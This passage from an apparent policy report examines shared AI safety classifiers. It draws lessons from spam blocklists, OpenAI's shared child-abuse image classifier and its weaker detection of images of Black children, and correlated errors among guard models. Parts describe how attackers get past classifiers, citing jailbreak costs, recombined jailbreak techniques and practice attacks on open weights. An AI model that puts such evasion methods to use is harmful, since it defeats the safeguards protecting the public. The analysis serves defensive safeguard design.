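Not all operators follow this advice. Li and colleagues found three that charged up to $500 for early removal. They also showed that outsiders could get an innocent server onto the lists of 14 operators. Their test server appeared on Spamhaus's list within three minutes and stayed for seven days. Five of the 14 operators acknowledged the problem, but only one was willing to fix it, and the others held back because of the cost. A false entry can also do harm beyond email, because four domain registries delete domain names that appear on blocklists.

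Some senders have sued over being listed. In 2006 e360 Insight, an email marketing company, sued Spamhaus in Illinois for defamation and interference with its business after Spamhaus listed it as a known spammer. Spamhaus disputed the court's authority over a British organisation and then stopped defending itself, so e360 won by default and the judge awarded it $11,715,000. An appeals court upheld the default judgment the next year but cancelled the damages and an injunction, according to FindLaw's *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007).

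After a trial about damages alone, the award fell to $27,002. The appeals court then reduced it to three dollars because e360 had given evidence of lost revenue but not of lost profit, as Judge Hamilton explains in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (2011). Spamhaus (2011) called this a victory. But Spamhaus had lost by default, so no court decided whether listing e360 was lawful. Spamhaus had also spent five years defending a free list.

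Hamilton also observes that internet companies used Spamhaus's list to block email, and that Spamhaus blocked none itself. The maker of a shared AI classifier could make the same point about the providers that use it. The case does not settle whether that would be a good defence.

### The list that blocked everyone

ORDB was a popular volunteer-run list of open relays, which are mail servers that forward messages for anyone. It closed on 18 December 2006. According to its closing statement, quoted in *Status of relays.ordb.org* (2007), the volunteers were busy with other parts of their lives, and spammers had changed tactics, so lists of open relays were no longer the best defence. Many administrators never removed ORDB from their settings, which had little effect at first because lookups went unanswered.

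On 25 March 2008, the defunct spam blocklist ORDB began answering every lookup as "listed", and mail servers that still used it started rejecting all incoming email. Siles (2008), in *ORDB.org blocklisting all IP addresses*, warned that many spam filters used ORDB by default, so some administrators may not have known that they depended on it. The reason for the change was unclear at the time. *Help, we're listed on ORDB!* (2008) explains that operators of dead lists do this to stop the remaining lookups, which continue to load their servers.

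Lewis and Sergeant later wrote that a closing list must never do this. They want operators to give at least a month's warning and to keep the domain name indefinitely, so that a new owner cannot take over the lookups. Under the rules Levine describes, every list of ordinary IP addresses must include the test address 127.0.0.2 and leave out 127.0.0.1. A mail server that regularly looks up both will detect if a list has started to flag everything or nothing.

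AI providers could easily copy this test. A provider that uses a hosted classifier could regularly send it one plainly harmful request and one plainly harmless one, and alert its staff if both get the same verdict. This would catch a total failure like ORDB's, but not a gradual loss of accuracy.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is that a blocklist checks the sender, while a safety classifier has to assess the meaning of a text, often one that nobody has written before. A blocklist lookup gives the same answer whatever the message contains. Blocklists have no real equivalent of the transfer problem, because an address is the same for every mail server. A hosted classifier also needs the users' messages, while a blocklist operator receives only an address.

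A list is also much quicker to correct. An operator can add or delete an entry in minutes, and other mail servers get the change as soon as their stored replies expire. The entry affects one address, so nobody has to retest the rest of the list. Developers have to retrain and retest a fixed-taxonomy classifier to correct it. Someone can rewrite the policy for a policy-conditioned classifier in an afternoon, but the new wording may change verdicts on other content. Guard models also often misapplied changed categories in Alibaba's tests.

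The same error rates produce very different results for spam and AI requests, because spam is common and dangerous AI requests are rare. About 80% of the email in the 2008 study was spam. With Spamhaus's recall of about 64% and false-positive rate of 0.6%, roughly 99.8% of its flags would be correct. On the hypothetical AI service from the first section, where one request in ten thousand is harmful, only about 1% of the flags from a classifier with those rates would be correct. Missing about a third of the harmful requests would also matter more, because a single missed request for weapons help could contribute to a disaster, while a missed spam message usually wastes a few seconds.

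Incentives may be the hardest difference to overcome. Mail companies benefit from spam filters themselves, because spam annoys their customers and uses up server capacity. When they block a legitimate message by mistake, part of the harm falls on an outside sender. An AI provider that blocks a request turns away its own customer, and the people it protects are mostly strangers. Blocklists spread because each mail company that adopted one benefited immediately. A free safety classifier offers AI providers less immediate benefit, so some may adopt it only if the law, large customers or fear of scandal push them to.

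There are exceptions. A shop that puts a chatbot on its website doesn't want strangers to use it for other purposes, and providers have their own reasons to stop fraud and automated abuse of their services. In these cases the provider is in much the same position as a mail server.

### Which kinds of AI sharing are most like a blocklist?

Lists of abusive accounts are the most similar to spam blocklists in what they record. If one AI provider bans a customer for trying to build malware, others could check whether new customers use the same email address or payment details. The technology already exists. Spamhaus Technology, the partner company that supplies Spamhaus's data, describes lists of hashes (digital fingerprints) of email addresses, malware files and cryptocurrency wallets.

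The best evidence on how much such sharing could achieve comes from Google. In *The Abuse Sharing Economy*, Thomas, Amira and colleagues (2016) combined two weeks of abuse reports from six Google services, including Gmail and YouTube, covering 45 million IP addresses. They estimated that an average service could block 14% of its abusive traffic using the others' reports. For fake accounts, the figure was as high as 43%. However, 62% of the abusive addresses also carried legitimate traffic, so blocking them outright would have shut out too many innocent users. They suggest that each service use the reports as one input to its own classifier.

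Such lists also go out of date quickly. Two thirds of the abusive addresses were active for only one day, because devices keep getting new ones. Accounts may last longer, but a determined person can open another. AI providers' products are more alike than Gmail and YouTube, so the same people may misuse several of them, and sharing could catch more than 14%. But Google was combining its own data, while rival companies would have to agree on what counts as abuse and how to protect customers' privacy. A mistake could exclude someone from several AI services at once, so a shared list of accounts would need the published criteria, expiry dates and quick appeals that Lewis and Sergeant recommend.

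File hashes work even more like blocklist entries. One provider can add a hash in minutes, and a match means the same thing to everyone who uses the list. Thomas and colleagues note that file hashes, unlike IP addresses, do not become outdated. But they identify only known files, so they can't flag a newly generated image or an original question about pathogens.

A list of known attack texts fits the comparison less well. It would catch people who paste in a jailbreak they found online, but changing a few words defeats an exact match. Attackers can also combine known techniques into hundreds of new jailbreaks, as FAR.AI's tester did, so a list of exact texts would always be far behind. Matching similar wording would catch more of them, but it would turn the list into a classifier, with a threshold and false positives.

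Hosted classifiers resemble blocklists mainly in that one operator serves many users. Classifying content is quite different from looking up an entry on a list.

A downloaded guard model is the least like a blocklist. It classifies content by its meaning and has no separate entries to correct. Its makers also cannot update the copies that providers run, so it can't fail the way ORDB did.

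## What happened when OpenAI shared its classifier for child abuse images?

Companies share lists of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and classifiers for detecting new material. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI added its own classifier, which approved organisations can use for free to detect CSAM in images. It is the closest working example of an AI lab offering other providers a classifier for a severe harm. The first results from other companies are encouraging but hard to compare. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier missed far more abuse images of Black children than of other children.

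### Recognising known images

Hash matching finds copies of images that somebody has already confirmed as abuse. An ordinary file hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so child-safety teams instead use perceptual hashes, which summarise what an image looks like. A resized or compressed copy gets nearly the same perceptual hash as the original. The software compares each upload's hash with the hashes of confirmed images and reports a match if two are close enough.

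A company needs both the software and a list. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends several of each. The software includes Microsoft's PhotoDNA, Meta's PDQ and YouTube's CSAI Match, which handles video. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit that runs the hotline where companies report abuse, provides lists. So does the Internet Watch Foundation, which also offers small businesses a matching service that takes little technical skill to install.

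Hash lists are as easy to share as spam blocklists, but they cannot identify newly made images. ROOST says offenders keep producing such images, for example through sexual extortion or with generative AI. A provider whose model makes images can use hash matching to check what users upload, but very little of what the model produces, since nearly every output is new.

### Recognising new images

A classifier estimates how likely an image is to show abuse, even if nobody has seen the image before. According to Safer by Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026), AI-generated images are still a small share of all abuse material, but AI has made such images quicker to produce and more realistic. Some show invented children, and others are altered versions of innocent photographs of real children.

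Before OpenAI released its own classifier, it used one from Thorn, a non-profit that makes child-safety tools. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes how the company checked uploads with this classifier and a Thorn hash library, and how some users had uploaded abuse images to ChatGPT and asked for detailed descriptions of them. So companies in this field were already using one another's classifiers. OpenAI's release gave them another free option and, for the first time, published test results.

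Such a classifier is difficult to build legally. Possessing child abuse images is a crime in most countries, and OpenAI notes that US law also forbids developers from testing their models' defences with them, even if the images are simulated. NCMEC helped by giving OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases, which OpenAI used to train and evaluate the classifier.

NCMEC's role was similar to that of the National Nuclear Security Administration in Anthropic's nuclear classifier. The nuclear agency supplied a list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to generate artificial conversations, whereas NCMEC could offer real cases for training OpenAI's classifier. A shared weapons classifier could be built from real cases only if a trusted organisation held a large collection of them.

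The classifier scores how likely an image is to show abuse and separately indicates whether the abuse material may be AI-generated. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) says no other widely available classifier provides that second signal. Reviewers can use it to help decide which images to examine first.

### Why users have to review and report

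OpenAI runs the classifier on its own servers and approves each organisation that wants to use it. ROOST says an applicant must have a way to review flagged images and report abuse to NCMEC. The classifier's score alone can't establish that an image is abusive, and a mistake could lead a company to report an innocent person for a serious crime. If the flag is right, the image may be evidence about a child in danger, so blocking it without reporting it could leave the child unprotected. OpenAI advises companies to include as much information in a report as they can, such as internet addresses and device identifiers, because it may help investigators find the suspect.

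Vetting probably also makes it harder for offenders to get access and test which images escape detection.

Without free software for reviewing and reporting images, these conditions would exclude many small companies. ROOST's free review tool, Coop, puts flagged images in a queue for trained staff, applies the company's rules, handles appeals and sends reports to NCMEC. Each company runs Coop on its own machines. ROOST calls it the only free tool that offers both review and reporting.

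ROOST argues that better access to such tools would help even out reporting. A few companies send nearly all the reports that hotlines receive, while thousands of registered providers send few or none. If more companies start looking for child abuse images, reports may rise even without an increase in abuse.

Companies that use free software must still pay reviewers. The AI video company Runway checks uploads against hash lists and with a classifier, and its staff examine every flag. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* says that the company sent NCMEC 516 reports in 2025, or about ten a week. The staff must also have looked at any images flagged wrongly. The work can be distressing, and OpenAI's guide recommends training and psychological support for reviewers.

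A provider also has to pick the right OpenAI service. The company's general classifier, the Moderation API, has a category for sexual content involving minors, but OpenAI's *Moderation* says this category covers only text, so an image sent without text scores 0 whatever it shows. A developer who did not know this might think the zero meant the image was safe. OpenAI also tells developers not to send suspected abuse images to the general classifier.

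Hosted services don't always need to receive the images themselves. *Initiate 2026* (2026), from the child-safety industry group Tech Coalition, describes a version of Google's Content Safety API that works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent an image. Companies compute the embeddings and send only those to Google. The Tech Coalition says this offers more privacy and faster checks. All six companies that tried Google's system at the group's 2026 hackathon got it working. The same approach could reduce one of the main drawbacks of hosted classifiers, that providers have to hand over their users' content.

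### What the tests found

OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would cut flags by 48% and still catch about as many abusive images. It also reports that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse, but this is mostly the same result. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 showed abuse, the new classifier would flag 520, of which about 100 showed abuse, so precision would rise from 10% to about 19%.

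The actual precision could be much higher or lower than in this example. A rise from 1% to 2% would fit OpenAI's estimate equally well. The estimate also does not establish recall, because both tools might miss many of the same images. The estimate is good evidence that reviewers at OpenAI would have about half as many images to check. According to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026), the images came from ChatGPT, so the estimate is weaker evidence for other companies.

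The classifier's precision also depends on how common abuse images are on each service, so a company cannot predict its reviewers' workload from another company's results.

Three early partners also tested the classifier. OpenAI announced their results, and each partner measured something different:

| Partner | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal, which hosts image and video models | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse images | Precision among the highest scores |
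| invideo AI, a video-making service | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often the company banned someone after a flag |
| SafetyKit, which sells content-review tools | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall on one type of image |

All three results could come from a single company, so they don't show that the classifier worked best for SafetyKit and worst for invideo AI. In a hypothetical example, the classifier flags 200 cases at one company, 50 of them with high confidence. Reviewers confirm 36 of those 50, or 72%, and the company bans users in 50 of the 200 cases, or one in four. In a separate test on 100 abusive drawings, the classifier finds 90.

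The share of bans is especially hard to interpret because it depends on the company's rules. Some companies start with a warning, as OpenAI now does when people try to find abuse material through ChatGPT, along with a 24-hour suspension. Such a company would ban fewer people than one that bans at the first offence, even if both received equally accurate flags.

fal's result is the most useful to a provider thinking of adopting the classifier. It shows that most of the strongest flags can be right on another company's service, although it leaves out the abuse that the classifier missed or scored lower. SafetyKit's result is encouraging for a type of image that a classifier trained mainly on photographs might miss, but it does not include false alarms. The partners may also be unrepresentative, since a company with poor results would have less reason to let OpenAI publish them.

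### Missed images of Black children

Along with the classifier, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document that describes how a model was built, how well it performed in tests and where it is weak. The card reports the results by the children's estimated age, race and sex. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) highlights the results by race. The main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

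The classifier therefore missed about 39% of the images tagged as Black, two and a half to four times the 10% to 15% it missed in the other groups. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance unless the test had very few images of Black children. Even with only 100, the margin of error on the 61% detection rate would be about ten percentage points, less than half the gap.

The effect on real services is less certain. Rodriguez and colleagues say that abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected if the test images are realistic. They also warn that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, so the tags may be a poor guide to which images are hard to classify. The cause of the disparity is not yet known, but it may be the training data. OpenAI depends on datasets from other organisations, and classifiers trained on different data, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image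 Database, may perform quite differently.

Providers that use the classifier can do little about the gap. They could lower the threshold for all images, which would catch more abuse of Black children but also send reviewers more harmless images. They cannot retrain the classifier, because OpenAI holds the weights and the law restricts the data. OpenAI could correct the hosted version for everyone at once, though users might then have to adjust their thresholds, as OpenAI already warns for updates to its Moderation API.

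Rodriguez and colleagues argue that a weakness has to be published before people can correct it. Companies have relied on a few classifiers whose makers disclosed very little about how accurate they were. A model card helps a child-safety team choose thresholds and decide when an image needs human review. It also shows developers what to improve and research funders where new work would help most. If other makers published similar results, the field could also agree on standard measures and track progress. The article cites earlier research on image recognition in which greater transparency led to less racial bias.

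Camille François, who co-wrote the article, works at ROOST, which connected its own tool to the classifier and had campaigned for model cards. But the argument does not depend on OpenAI's classifier being good. A gap of more than 20 points reflects badly on the product, but a provider that knows about it can at least avoid treating a low score as proof that an image is harmless.

Makers of such tools still have a reason not to publish their tools' failures. OpenAI has exposed itself to criticism and perhaps legal liability, while competitors with the same problem, or a worse one, have not. A customer might switch to another classifier just because nobody has published its failures. ROOST calls this a "tragedy of first movers". In response, it designed Coop to display a model card for every outside tool, with empty fields where the maker has not supplied information.

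Publication also doesn't guarantee a correction. OpenAI still has to find the cause and show that a new version performs better, and outsiders can't easily check because they can't lawfully collect test images. The model card calls for shared, independent tests of detection systems. ROOST has begun research into the accuracy of these tools, led by its scientific fellow Rebecca Portnoff. Such tests will need to cover more than race, because the classifier also performs worse on images of the youngest children and OpenAI has not tested it on video.

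### Sharing signals about accounts

An image classifier cannot detect an abuser who has not sent an image. Someone might contact a child in a game, continue the conversation on a messaging service and use an AI tool to make threats, leaving each company with only part of the evidence. Lantern, a programme run by the Tech Coalition, lets companies share signals about accounts and activity linked to child sexual exploitation. OpenAI joined in November 2026.

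Lantern is closer to a shared list of abusive accounts than to a classifier. A signal from one company can prompt another to look at an account it would otherwise have had no reason to check. OpenAI advises developers to use details such as usernames, email addresses and device identifiers to keep banned people from returning. Such details also let two companies recognise the same person. But the details can be out of date or belong to someone else, so a company should investigate a signal before banning anyone.

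Joining Lantern takes engineering work. Companies can connect their systems to it directly or use ThreatExchange, a sharing platform with a user interface. Nine companies worked on Lantern at the 2026 hackathon, in sessions run by Meta. According to the Tech Coalition, three of them successfully used the direct connection for the first time, and five others completed important steps towards joining.

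In other sessions at the hackathon, eleven companies tried OpenAI's text tools for detecting abusive conversations, such as grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust to abuse them. The Moderation API can screen messages quickly and pass the riskier ones to gpt-oss-safeguard. Participants found that gpt-oss-safeguard could turn long internal policy documents into usable instructions for moderation. It needed more work on conversations where the meaning of one message depends on those around it, as is often the case in grooming.

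## Would common classifiers make providers fail together?

Providers that share a classifier also share its mistakes. A harmful request that the classifier misses at one provider will get through at the others, and a user who is wrongly refused by one will be refused by all of them. Researchers who study hiring software call this kind of dependence algorithmic monoculture, but only some of their conclusions apply to AI safeguards.

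### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. It proves that monoculture can do harm even without the rare shock people usually worry about, such as a disease that wipes out a region's only crop.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. However accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both would rationally adopt even though they would hire better people on average without it. This happens because the second firm has to take the next name on the list the first firm used, while a separate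 ranking would give it an independent assessment of the remaining candidates.

This result does not apply to safeguards, because providers do not compete for a limited pool of requests. If a shared classifier is more accurate than the ones it replaces, providers make fewer errors on average. Even in hiring, the loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in a similar market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

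Another part of the theory is more relevant to safeguards. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied whether systems that share parts fail the same people. They measure this by dividing how often all the systems fail someone by how often that would happen if their errors were independent:

*H* = P(all systems fail) / (P(system 1 fails) × P(system 2 fails) × …)

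Independent errors give an *H* of 1, and higher values mean that failures fall on the same people.

In one experiment, models learned to predict facts such as employment and health insurance from US census data. Models trained on the same examples usually had a higher *H* than models trained on separate examples from the same source. Their average accuracy was almost identical, so accuracy figures alone would not reveal the problem. Sharing a base model had mixed effects. With photographs, models built on a common base had a lower *H* than models trained from scratch, perhaps because the base had learned from much more varied data.

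### Five providers and one request

Suppose five providers each use a classifier that misses 10% of harmful requests, and someone sends the same harmful request to all five. If the errors are independent, all five catch it 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so at least one misses it 41% of the time.

| | Five classifiers with independent errors | One shared classifier |
|---|---|---|
| At least one provider misses the request | 41% | 10% |
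| All five miss it | 0.001% | 10% |
| Average number of providers that miss it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Although *H* is 10,000 with the shared classifier, a misuser who needs only one answer is four times as likely to get it when the classifiers are independent. Measured by that likelihood, a shared classifier could miss up to 41% of harmful requests before it did worse than five independent ones that each miss 10%.

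The advantage of sharing has limits. If a misuser can try five wordings of a request, and the classifier's errors on them are independent, the misuser gets past the shared classifier 41% of the time, compared with 93% for five separate classifiers. If the harm grows with the number of providers that help, as it might for a large fraud operation, sharing doesn't change the average harm. And if a sixth provider has no classifier, the misuser can go there instead.

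Sharing a classifier is worse for people whose harmless requests it wrongly blocks. If five providers share a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate, it blocks one in 100 harmless requests at all five. Five independent classifiers with the same rate would all block only one in ten billion.

At present, users refused by one model can often get an answer from another. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the harmless prompts in *RefusalBench*, while 12 of the 19 models refused fewer than 7%. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), wrongful refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.7% across 21 models. Different models can still refuse many of the same prompts. *FalseReject* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, so users turned away by GPT-4.5 could get an answer from Claude about a third of the time. These figures mainly concern models' own refusals.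 If every provider put the same classifier in front of its model, users would lose much of this choice.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that people overstate this kind of exclusion in hiring. With 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people go without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm. But they accept that separate algorithms would help applicants if every employer hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, which employers do not do. Safety classifiers do work this way, because they have no quota of requests to let through. The objection that Hedden and Raghavan reject for hiring therefore applies to shared classifiers.

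Exclusion can also affect whole groups. OpenAI's image classifier misses more abuse images of Black children than of other children. If every provider relied on it alone, Black children would have less protection everywhere.

Sharing also weakens the protection of a provider that unknowingly runs the same check twice. A small company might rent a model from a host that already screens requests with the shared classifier, then add the same classifier to its own app. If each check misses 10% of harmful requests, two independent checks would both miss only 1%. Two copies with the same settings still miss 10%, so the second adds cost but no protection.

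### How independent are separate classifiers?

The 41% in the example holds only if separate classifiers make unrelated mistakes, and the evidence is against that. In the largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 general language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models become more similar as they become more capable.

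These results are suggestive, but choosing the same wrong answer is different from being wrong on the same questions. A guard model usually has only two possible verdicts, so two guards that are both wrong always agree. The important measure for a safeguard is how often both are wrong.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks on AI agents' actions fail together, using 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% and a judge missed 10.5%, but their errors were much closer to independent, with both missing 1.3% compared with 1.4% expected. The rules look for patterns in the text, while the judges interpret what an action would do, so it makes sense that they fail on different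 cases.

For any two checks, the chance that both miss the same request is

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. When Yang counted passing a case to a human as a miss, the median correlation between two judges was 0.43. With miss rates of 10%, that gives 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.09, or about 4.9%. A second judge would therefore roughly halve the misses, where an independent one would cut them by nine tenths.

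If misses in the five-provider example had the same correlation, 0.43, at least one of the five classifiers would miss a given request about 23% of the time, and all five would miss it about 1.8% of the time. These figures come from the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model in which some requests are harder to recognise than others. Sharing one classifier would therefore reduce the misuser's chance of getting a request through from 23% to 10%, a smaller benefit than the simple example suggests. The 0.43 is only a rough guide for guard models, because Yang's judges were general chat models, three of the four came from one vendor, and nobody was trying to evade them.

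There is less evidence on guard models themselves. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three of them using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Llama Guard and WildGuard scored 0.66, and the pairs that included ShieldGemma scored 0.47 and 0.48. The guards flagged similar shares of answers (14% to 20%) but were sensitive to different kinds of harm. The guards are therefore not interchangeable, but kappa also counts cases where both guards are right, so it does not measure how often they fail together.

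Providers' errors would still be somewhat correlated even if every classifier had a different maker, because some requests are hard for all classifiers. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards of different types around each of two small open-weight models. On the main model, differences in how easily the unprotected model gave harmful answers explained 71% of the correlation between safeguards other than the guard model. On the other model, which was harder to attack, the share was about half as large. Yang puts the share due to difficulty at 32% to 62%, depending on how one measures it.

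### Separate brands with common parts

Guard models with different names often have common origins. Wu and colleagues list the base models and training data of the guards they tested:

- Meta's Llama Guard 3 and NVIDIA's NemotronGuard both start from Llama 3.1.
- Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard both start from Qwen 3.
- Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma both learned partly from HH-RLHF, a public set of human judgements about AI answers.

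According to *Opir* (2026), NVIDIA made its first Aegis guard by training Llama Guard further, and PolyGuard's developers built on WildGuard's training data. A provider that runs both Llama Guard and Aegis may therefore be getting less extra protection than it would from two independently developed classifiers.

How much less is unclear. In Kim and colleagues' study, a shared architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points across a set of 349 models, a noticeable effect but far from enough to make the models identical. Later training can also matter a great deal. NemotronGuard scored 13 to 17 points higher than Llama Guard 3 on the answers in Wu and colleagues' tests, although the two share a base model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses AI-written software, calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence because companies train on overlapping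 public data, adapt the same base models and use the same tests.

LatchBio's results also suggest common weaknesses, since five of the six guards it tested refused some of the same legitimate biology tasks. A provider adding a second guard should therefore compare both guards' errors on the same labelled examples, because the provider can infer little from their brands, or even their separate accuracy scores, about how often both will fail on the same input.

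### A common target for attackers

So far, error rates have been treated as constant, but attackers can raise them by looking for ways past a classifier. The more providers use the same classifier, the more an attacker can earn by getting past it. Suppose someone who sells jailbreaks can earn $1,000 by getting past one provider's classifier, but finding a way to do so takes $3,000 of work. If five providers each had a separate classifier, attacking any one of them would lose money. If all five shared a classifier, the same work could earn $5,000.

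Hedden and Raghavan discuss a similar problem in hiring, where a single shared algorithm gives applicants one big target to game. They reply that separate algorithms may also encourage gaming, because an applicant can concentrate on a single firm. This reply is especially strong for a misuser who needs only one answer. In FAR.AI's tests, the cheapest universal jailbreak cost $24 to find, while one for the best-protected models would probably have cost over $14,000. A misuser who can choose between providers will pay the lower price. If providers pooled their money to build one strong classifier, the cheapest jailbreak could become much more expensive to find, even though more people would be looking for it.

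Publishing a classifier's weights makes attacks easier to develop, because attackers can practise on their own computers, where no provider can limit or ban them. *OpenAI's new safety tools*, a Fortune article by Nolan (2025), reports experts' reactions to gpt-oss-safeguard. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, said that open classifiers could help attackers as well as defenders. Nolan adds that attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones, so publishing one classifier may also weaken others.

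Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute replied that sharing how defences work may cause "short-term pain" but produces defences that are hard to get around in the long term. More people can test an open classifier and suggest improvements. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that determined attackers succeed anyway, so open tools are still useful against everyone else. His team had accidentally found a method that bypassed the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time.

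Trager's argument is weaker now than it was in November 2025, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two of the four models it tested in 2026. Secrecy and account bans may partly explain that result. Mavroudis's argument depends on people fixing the weaknesses that outsiders find, and on providers installing the fixes. It is more convincing for everyday harms, where a few extra failures are tolerable while the classifier improves, than for weapons, where one failure could be disastrous.

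A provider can also use a public policy-conditioned classifier while keeping its own policy, threshold and additional checks private. An attacker could still study the classifier but would be less sure that an attack would work on that provider's service.

### One faulty update

A shared component can also fail without an attacker. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which watches for attacks on customers' computers. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* says the update caused a worldwide outage on millions of Windows machines, disrupting airlines, banks and healthcare. CrowdStrike had about 29,000 customers, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update*.

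CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update required the software to check 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When it tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed. Earlier updates and the tests had accepted any value in the last position, so the software had never needed to read it. Ten days later, about 99% of the affected software was running again.

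A shared classifier would not normally have such deep access to a computer, so a fault in it should not crash the whole machine. But a fault could spread in a similar way. The faulty update was configuration data rather than a new program, and customers received it automatically. An edited policy or a new threshold for a hosted classifier would also be a small configuration change, and it could affect every provider within minutes.

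A failure at the internet company Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 is an even closer parallel, because it involved a classifier. Cloudflare carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites and uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a bot. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a database change filled the model's configuration file with duplicate entries, which pushed the file over a size limit. Its network received a new version every few minutes, so the fault spread quickly.

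Customers on Cloudflare's newer software got error pages. On the older software, the classifier kept running but scored every visitor as a bot, so websites that blocked bots turned away many real people. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reports that the disruption lasted about five and a half hours. A shared component has therefore already caused simultaneous outages at competing AI companies.

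### What providers can do about it

The simplest remedy is for providers to set different thresholds on the same classifier. Suppose five providers' thresholds lead them to miss 5%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 15% of harmful requests. Because they all use the same scores, anything the strictest provider misses also gets past the others. So 15% of harmful requests get past at least one provider, and 5% get past all five. With different thresholds, users wrongly refused by one provider can try a more lenient one, but so can misusers. Different thresholds do not help when the classifier scores a harmful request as completely safe.

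A private extra layer is more useful if it works differently from the shared classifier. Fixed rules worked well as such a layer in Yang's tests, although they missed 53% of harmful actions in a set from areas they had not been written for. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rules' own misses by a fifth but caught no more of the harmful actions that three language-model judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of harmful actions alone, still caught a few that had got past three judges. So the best test of an extra layer is how many of the shared classifier's misses it catches. A company with access to its model's weights could also add an activation probe, whose errors overlapped less with those of a text classifier in Anthropic's tests.

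Using several classifiers can help, but the way providers combine them matters. They could divide themselves between two classifiers, or every provider could run both and block whatever either one flags. The following figures assume that each classifier misses 10% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.43 for both kinds of error:

| Arrangement | Harmful request gets through somewhere | Harmless request refused everywhere |
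|---|---|---|
| Every provider uses the same classifier | 10% | 1% |
| Some use one classifier and some the other | 15% | 0.4% |
| Every provider uses both | 5% | 1.6% |

Running both classifiers at every provider protects better against misusers, but dividing providers between the two is better for wrongly refused users. For severe harms such as weapons, running both may be worth the extra cost and refusals. For milder harms, where wrongful refusals matter more, some variety between providers is probably better. False alarms can also add up faster than expected. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined their seven safeguards, the stack refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% they had predicted from testing each one separately.

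Letting several classifiers vote is a less reliable solution. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 general models on legal questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that many of the most dangerous errors made by groups of three medical models were unanimous, so a vote would not catch them.

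Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining several algorithms into one shared system, which can be at least as accurate as using them separately, though they doubt whether this is practical in hiring. It may be easier for safeguards, since one service could run several guard models and return a combined score. This reduces the misses that providers share, but an outage would still affect every provider that depends on the service.

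Staged updates deal with outages more directly. CrowdStrike now sends new content to a small group of machines first and watches for crashes and false alarms before gradually extending it. It has also given customers more control over when updates arrive. A shared classifier's makers could do the same, starting with volunteers or low-risk services. However, staging delays updates. Cloudflare sends out its bot-detection file quickly because attackers change their methods quickly, and the classifier's makers would face the same pressure after someone published a jailbreak. They could stage routine improvements over days and release urgent ones faster, with an easy way to return to the previous version.

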